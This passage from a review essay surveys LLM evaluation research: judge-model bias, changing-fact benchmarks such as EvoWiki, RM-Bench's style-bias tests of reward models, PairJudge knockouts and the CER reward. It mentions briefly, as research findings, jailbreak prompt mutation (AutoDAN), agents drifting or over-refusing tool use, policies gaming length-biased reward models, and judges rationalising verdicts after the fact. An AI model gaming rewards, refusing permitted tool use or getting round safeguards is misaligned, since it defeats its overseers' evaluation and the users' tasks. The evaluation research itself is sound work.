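Some of Vicuna's lead may also have come from its writing style. Bai and colleagues used ChatGPT to reword Vicuna's answers, and people selected 100 reworded answers that were equal in quality to the originals. GPT-4 still tended to judge the reworded ones better. If GPT-4 favours ChatGPT's style, a model trained on ChatGPT's conversations has an advantage unrelated to knowledge.

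Their remedy was peer examination, in which several models take turns as examiner and then vote. ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and Vicuna each set 100 questions and marked the other three models' answers. The marks depended heavily on the examiner. Claude gave full marks to only 41% or 42% of each model's answers, while the other three examiners gave full marks to at least 92%. Claude's own average was 98%, partly because it was the only model that Claude didn't mark.

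The final ranking was Claude, ChatGPT, Bard, Vicuna, matching a popular leaderboard based on human votes. This ranking must come from the head-to-head comparisons, because Vicuna came second on marks even after the researchers adjusted for strictness. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because the ranking covers only four models.

### Facts that go out of date

New questions don't help if the answer key is old. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *EvoWiki*, which appeared at ACL in 2025, went back to knowledge graphs to keep the answers current. They compared versions of Wikidata and Wikipedia from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024, with January 2024 standing for the date when a model's training data ends. They sorted facts about people into three groups:

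- **Stable** facts stayed the same throughout, such as a person's place of birth.
- **Evolved** facts existed by September 2021 but changed later, such as a footballer's club.
- **Uncharted** facts first appeared after January 2024.

A program turns each triple into a question, so (Barack Obama, spouse, Michelle Obama) becomes one about who Obama's spouse is. It keeps only facts that the relevant Wikipedia page mentions, and can repeat the process with newer versions and dates. The first edition had 3,819 stable, 3,491 evolved and 2,954 uncharted questions. The table gives the percentage of single-step questions that Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, answered correctly.

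| What the model had to go on | Stable | Evolved | Uncharted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its memory | 31.6 | 7.0 | 10.8 |
| Passages found by a search program | 77.9 | 49.0 | 72.7 |
| A sentence containing the answer | 86.9 | 75.2 | 83.5 |

Changed facts were the hardest in every row. When the model answered from memory, its score on them rose from 7.0% to 24.6% if outdated answers also counted, so it often knew the old fact. Even with the right sentence in the prompt, it did worse on changed facts than on new ones, which suggests that old knowledge interferes. Search helped much less with questions that need several steps. Llama correctly answered 22.2% of multi-step questions about stable facts from memory and 19.4% with search.

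The score of 10.8% on uncharted facts is surprising, since the model should never have seen them. Some correct answers may be good guesses. Others may concern older facts that an editor didn't add to Wikidata until 2024. The model could also have learned some of the "evolved" facts in training, because that group can include changes between 2021 and January 2024. The groups are therefore only a rough guide to what a model has seen. Mistral 7B, the other model tested, had similar scores from memory, but both models are small and now old.

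### Finite tests and growing abilities

In their 2025 survey, Cao and colleagues argued that updating the questions is not enough. Models keep improving with more computing power and data, seemingly without limit, but a test set has to stay small enough to run, so the gap between what models can do and what tests cover will grow. They call this the evaluation generalization issue. The gap also makes leaks more damaging, because a model that has memorised the test looks strong on the abilities the test measures.

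The argument works best for abilities nobody has thought to test. For a known ability, a finite test can be adequate, just as a poll of a thousand people can estimate the opinion of a country. The test stops working when its questions leak or when people use the model for tasks unlike those it sampled.

Cao and colleagues discuss two ways forward. One is to predict a large model's performance from the results of smaller ones. The other is the Model Utilization Index, from Cao's other first-author preprint of April 2025, which uses measurements from inside a model to estimate how much effort a task takes. If two models score the same, the one that needed less effort is probably more capable. If the internal measurements do track effort, the index could reveal ability that the test doesn't measure.

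The survey has a broader view of safety than Cao's 2023 documents. It treats safety as one of five core capabilities, alongside knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and understanding several kinds of input. Cao and colleagues divide safety tests into four groups:

- **Content safety** is about whether a model recognises or refuses harmful text. ToxiGen, for example, has 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups, each labelled toxic or benign.
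- **Trustworthiness** tests cover several concerns at once, such as bias, privacy and ethics.
- **Adversarial robustness** is about deliberate attempts to get round a model's safeguards. One method, AutoDAN, repeatedly mutates and recombines prompts to make them more effective.
- **Agentic safety** concerns models that use tools or act for a user, and can do harm through actions as well as words. Agent-SafetyBench has 2,000 test cases in 349 simulated environments.

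Cao and colleagues consider agents the hardest to test, because the tester has to simulate a whole environment. An agent may also behave well at first and drift after many steps, so a short test can miss the problem. An agent with too many restrictions may refuse to use its tools at all, which makes it safe but useless.

Many of these tests rely on another LLM to decide whether a response is acceptable. According to the survey, such judges have biases of their own, including a preference for long answers or a particular style, and can introduce errors if they are not carefully validated. Some leaderboards now correct for length and style. Peer examination helps only where the judges' biases differ. If they all favour long answers, their combined vote will too. The same bias does more harm when the judge's scores are used to train a model, which is the concern behind RM-Bench.

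*A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025), a review of 283 benchmarks by other researchers, similarly found static datasets inadequate for models that work in changing environments and alongside other agents.

Cao's newest evaluation work is moving towards agents. dblp's *Yixin Cao 0002* entry lists two such preprints from January 2026. Task2Quiz, with Siyuan Liu as first author, is about what agents understand of their environment, and EMemBench, with Xinze Li as first author, is about their memory of past episodes. EvoArena, a benchmark from June 2026, extends the problem of changing facts to agents by testing whether they can keep up when a software interface, a codebase or a user's preferences change while they are working.

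## Reward models and rewards for reasoning

### How a reward model learns

Once a language model can produce fluent text, developers usually train it further by having it answer questions and reinforcing the better answers. People can't grade millions of answers, so developers often use a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a score. Researchers call the language model that learns from these scores the policy model. Developers can also use a reward model to choose the best of several finished answers.

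Reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same question, where a person or another model has chosen the better one. For a question x, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

−log σ(R(x, y_chosen) − R(x, y_rejected))

Here R is the score, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the chosen answer is better. The loss is near zero when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one, and it grows as that gap shrinks and then reverses.

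RM-Bench (October 2024), the test for reward models with Yantao Liu as first author and Cao as a co-author, opens with an example about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement". A longer version of the wrong answer, with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, got 4.66.

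With the correct answer as the chosen one, the scores in the first pair differ by 0.01, which gives a probability of 50.2% and a loss of 0.688, hardly better than the 0.693 of a coin toss. The correct answer scores 0.18 lower than the longer answer, which gives a probability of 45.5% and a loss of 0.787. A lead of two points would have given a probability of 88% and a loss of 0.127. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged, and a score of 4.48 means nothing on its own.

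Style bias is a preference for answers that are longer or better formatted, whether or not they are correct. At least part of it comes from the training data. In open collections of preference pairs, the longer answer is chosen 56% to 63% of the time, according to figures cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). Reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong preference for length, and a policy model can then raise its score by writing more.

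### Separating substance from style

Many earlier tests paired an answer from a strong language model with one from a weak model, so a reward model could pass by recognising the strong model's style. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o for both answers. They deliberately introduced factual errors into the chat answers. For maths and code, they paired a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same problem.

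RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts: 529 on maths, 441 on safety, 228 on code and 129 from general chat. Some of the safety prompts sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the right response to these is to help.

Each right and each wrong answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and so on). Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt:

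- **Easy** accuracy averages the three in which the right answer has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal** accuracy averages the three in which the styles match.
- **Hard** accuracy averages the three in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

In the hard comparisons for chat prompts, the short right answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the formatted wrong ones average 489.

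The table shows some of the scores from 2024, followed by two later models. Guessing would give 50% everywhere.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
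| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
| The same, with more preference data | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |

The reward model with the highest average score on RM-Bench in 2024 got 46.6% on the hard comparisons, below the 50% expected by chance, and only 28.4% on hard maths. The paper's abstract presents 46.6% as typical of the state of the art, but seven of the top 20 models scored above 50% on the hard comparisons.

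A high score on hard comparisons doesn't prove that style has no effect on a model's scores, either. SOLAR did better on hard comparisons than on easy ones, which suggests that it gives plain answers higher scores. A model that scored only substance would be about equally accurate at all three levels of difficulty.

Liu and colleagues also tested models trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They scored each answer by how much more likely the policy was to produce it after training than before. With the same data, these scores beat ordinary reward models by 2.0 to 5.3 points.

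### The scores of 2026

The highest RM-Bench average in the 2026 papers considered here is the 96.0 in the table, which Wang and colleagues reproduce from the Skywork-V2 paper. Skywork-V2's developers relied mainly on data, selecting 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. The base model also matters. A Skywork-V2 model built on Qwen3-8B, which is similar in size to the top-scoring model, scored only 70.1 on hard comparisons. *Skill-RM* (2026), a quite different system, averaged 91.5 with a 27-billion-parameter language model as the judge.

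Style bias is still common in models trained on less data. In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) trained a reward model on about 40,500 human-labelled pairs. It scored 93.5 on easy comparisons and 43.0 on hard ones, similar to models from 2024.

Wang and colleagues tried to remove the bias without collecting new data. They estimated how each training pair affected the easy, normal and hard losses, reweighted the pairs accordingly and retrained the model. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and the average hardly changed. When they set the weights by length alone, hard accuracy reached 72.0% and easy accuracy dropped to 46.3%, so the model had the opposite bias. They used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the result, which makes the gain less impressive than one on an unseen test.

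### Does a good score predict good training?

A reward model is only useful if it trains good policies. Liu and colleagues offer thin evidence for their claim that RM-Bench "strongly correlates" with the performance of policy models. They compared the RM-Bench scores of four reward models, trained on different preference data, with the maths, code and safety results of the four policies trained with them. The correlation was r = 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation, with p = 0.07. This means that if there were no relation, a correlation at least this strong would turn up about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

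The p-value fits a calculation with 12 points, presumably four models in each of three subjects. Those points are not independent, because they come from only four models, so the real uncertainty is larger. Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy for maths and safety but normal accuracy for code. They explain that code answers tend to share one style, but such choices make a favourable result by chance more likely. RewardBench, an older test, had a correlation of only 0.21, although with so few points that difference could easily be due to chance too.

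Later work gives more reason to doubt fixed tests in general. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs, but in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the judges that answer at once reached a higher peak. This may be because a policy's stories change during training, so the judge soon has to grade text unlike its test set. The experiment covered only creative writing, though, and used another language model to evaluate which policies were better.

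In *R-Align* (2026), two judges had similar scores on several benchmarks, but a policy trained with one of them, RRM-32B, collapsed while its reward kept rising. RM-Bench was not among those benchmarks, but it would probably not have revealed the problem either, since *Skill-RM* lists RRM-32B at 85.4, well above any score in the 2024 results.

Fixed tests also become less useful over time. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) calls RewardBench close to saturation and mentions a flaw in its maths questions, where the preferred answer often has its result in a box and the rejected one doesn't. It treats RM-Bench as an effective alternative, but the top score on RM-Bench is now 96, which leaves little room to separate the best models.

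Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* that public test sets cover too little and invite overfitting. (This is Peibei Cao, not Yixin Cao.) They had ten reward models score fresh answers, picked the 450 cases where pairs of models disagreed most, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 which model was right. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 92.8 on RM-Bench, came last, agreeing with Claude in only 24.9% of its cases. An older Skywork model with a much lower RM-Bench score came first, agreeing with Claude in 91.6%.

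Overfitting is only one explanation for this reversal. If Claude is biased towards longer or better formatted answers, a reward model that is less influenced by style would lose many of these disputes. Luo and colleagues would need human judges, or questions with checkable answers, to tell these explanations apart.

Accuracy can also hide poor reasoning, as in Cao's earlier work on knowledge graphs. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained judge models to compare two answers on several criteria before giving a verdict. When they rewarded mainly the final verdict, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The models seemed to choose a verdict first and generate reasons for it afterwards. Rewarding the separate judgments as well, and guiding the choice of criteria, raised verdict accuracy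 to 76.7% and criteria accuracy to 65.8%.

### A knockout between answers

A reward model's scores mean little on their own, so one option is to drop them. In *PairJudge RM*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a model that reads two solutions to a maths problem, checks each in writing and labels each correct or incorrect. Yantao Liu is again first author, and Cao is a co-author.

The purpose is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N solutions and something has to pick one. PairJudge RM does this by a knockout:

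1. It puts solutions with the same final answer in one team.
2. It pairs solutions from different teams and judges each pair.
3. A solution judged correct goes through if its opponent is judged incorrect. If both seem correct, one goes through at random, and if both seem incorrect, both are out.
4. The rounds continue until one solution is left or all the survivors share an answer.

In one problem, a regular hexagon consists of six equilateral triangles, each with a perimeter of 21 inches, and the task is to find the hexagon's perimeter. One solution divides 21 by 3 to get a side of 7 and multiplies by 6 to get 42. Another multiplies 21 by 6 to get 126, which also counts the sides inside the hexagon. PairJudge RM correctly advances the first solution. Scoring solutions one at a time can be erratic. On the same problem, a model that worked this way gave two nearly identical correct solutions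 probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.9999.

Liu and colleagues built the training data from 426,000 maths problems, selected from about 860,000. They used Llama 3.1 8B to write 24 solutions to each problem and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to judge the solutions in 343,000 knockout tournaments, which produced 2.2 million comparisons. Gemini labelled both solutions correctly in 1.3 million comparisons, and 432,000 of those passed a format check. They used these to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The API fees came to about $2,000, and training took about 24 hours on eight H100 graphics processors.

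The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three language models and over 16, 32 and 64 solutions per problem. Majority voting picks the most common answer.

| Method | MATH-500 | Olympiad Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Best scoring reward model on each test | 66.3 | 30.0 |
| Majority voting | 69.4 | 32.8 |
| PairJudge RM | 73.0 | 33.9 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the gains of 6.7 and 3.9 points over other reward models. Majority voting is the fairer comparison because it outperformed all of those models and needs no judge. The gains over voting are 3.6 and 1.1 points, and on Olympiad Bench voting did better in two of the nine settings. The knockout helps most on hard problems, where the most common answer is often wrong. On the hardest quarter of MATH-500, with solutions by Llama 3.1 70B, it found a correct solution for 22% of problems, compared with 14% for the better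 of two scoring models.

In a separate test, judging solutions in pairs was also more accurate than judging them one at a time (67.3% versus 62.3%). But the two solutions in each pair always had different answers, so at most one could be right. This hint probably accounts for some of the advantage.

The main drawback is speed, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Each match requires a written check of two solutions. Every match removes at least one solution, so 64 solutions need at most 63 matches, compared with 2,016 for a full round robin. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which introduced RRM-32B, used both a knockout and ratings based on all pairings. With eight solutions per problem, the ratings were only 0.3 points more accurate than the knockout (90.3% against 90.0%), which needs fewer matches.

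### When a program can't check the answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can train a model on many maths problems without a reward model. The policy model writes a solution and a final answer, and a program compares the final answer with a reference answer. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

This works badly when a correct answer can take many forms. If the question is whether quantum physics is deterministic and the reference is "No", a simple rule gives no reward to "Quantum physics is not deterministic". Developers can train another language model as a verifier, but that model also has to be trained and run, and it can make mistakes.

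Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, use the policy model itself. Changyi Xiao is first author and Cao the corresponding author. Their reward (CER) looks at the solutions that tend to lead to a given answer and measures how likely the same solutions are to lead to the reference answer. For an answer a and a reference a*, the estimate from M sampled solutions s₁ to s_M is

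CER(a) = [π(a|s₁) π(a*|s₁) + … + π(a|s_M) π(a*|s_M)] / [π(a|s₁) + … + π(a|s_M)]

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy model gives the answer a after writing the solution s. The result is an average of the reference answer's probabilities, with more weight on solutions that make a likely.

Suppose the reference answer is 14 and there are two sampled solutions. After the first, the model answers 14 with probability 0.9 and 13 with probability 0.1. After the second, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8.

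- CER(14) = (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.77
- CER(13) = (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.28

The model answers 14 in 55% of cases overall and 13 in 45%, so the average reward under CER is 0.55 × 0.77 + 0.45 × 0.28 = 0.55. Rewarding only exact matches would give the same average but reward fewer answers. Xiao and colleagues prove that the two averages are always equal.

The model's 16 attempts at the quantum physics question used ten different wordings. All 16 received some reward, while requiring an exact match would have rewarded only the two that said just "No".

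Xiao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, once on 50,000 university-level questions outside maths and once on 7,500 maths problems. The table gives the average score on six tests, four of maths and two of general knowledge.

| Reward | 4B, general | 8B, general | 4B, maths | 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.8 | 38.9 | 30.8 | 38.9 |
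| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 44.7 |
| Hand-written rules | 47.6 | 51.7 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
| Learned verifier | 47.7 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 50.3 |
| CER | 48.7 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 50.8 |
| Rules and CER, averaged | 49.0 | 52.5 | 48.2 | 51.4 |

CER did slightly better than the rules and the learned verifier after general training, and slightly worse than the rules after maths training. Most of these gaps are a point or less, and Xiao and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between repeated training runs, so some may be noise. The clearest gain was on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, where the 8B model scored 69.7 after general training with CER, compared with 66.6 with rules and 67.3 with the learned verifier. But both general tests are multiple choice, so they don't directly measure whether CER improves the free-form answers it was designed for.

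CER reuses solutions already sampled during training, but it has to compute many extra probabilities. In the 4B general run, training with CER took 67.4 hours with 16 samples per estimate, compared with 57.5 hours for the learned verifier and 54.7 for the rules. With four samples, CER took 55.6 hours and its average score was still 48.0.

### Is 13 partly right?

One training question was how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in 3. The correct answer, 14, received a reward of 0.752, while the wrong answers 13 and 94 received 0.313 and 0.00004. Xiao and colleagues attribute the reward for 13 to its numerical closeness to 14, but the formula does not measure numerical distance. The answer 13 received partial credit because solutions leading to it also make 14 fairly likely.

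The multiples run from 63 to 973 in 13 steps of 70, so there are 14 of them. A solution that counts the steps instead of the numbers gives 13 and is nearly right, while 94 probably comes from a worse mistake. Partial credit is therefore a useful signal about the model's reasoning, especially when no attempt is correct, because exact matching would then give every attempt zero and the model would learn nothing.

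A reward of 0.313 is misleading as a grade for the answer, because a count of 13 is wrong. The harm depends on the other attempts, since the training method compares each reward with the average of the others. If most attempts earn 0.752, the reward for answering 13 is below average and training discourages that attempt. If most earn almost nothing, training reinforces the attempt, including its omission of the last step.

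The proof about equal averages doesn't rule this out. Training treats each reward as a fixed number, so two rewards with the same average can still push the model in different directions. But together with a second proof by Xiao and colleagues, it implies that the reference answer never earns less than the average, at least when CER is computed exactly.

A wrong answer can still receive a higher reward than the right one. Suppose the correct answer is 14, and one solution leads to 14 with probability 0.6 and to 13 with probability 0.4, while another leads to 14 with probability 0.1 and to 94 with probability 0.9. Then 13 receives a reward of 0.60 and 14 only 0.53, because 13 comes only from the better solution. This effect may be harmless with free-form answers, since the "wrong" answer could be a good paraphrase of the reference, but with numbers it is an error that a simple rule would detect.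 This may partly explain why averaging CER with the rules beat CER alone in all four training runs.
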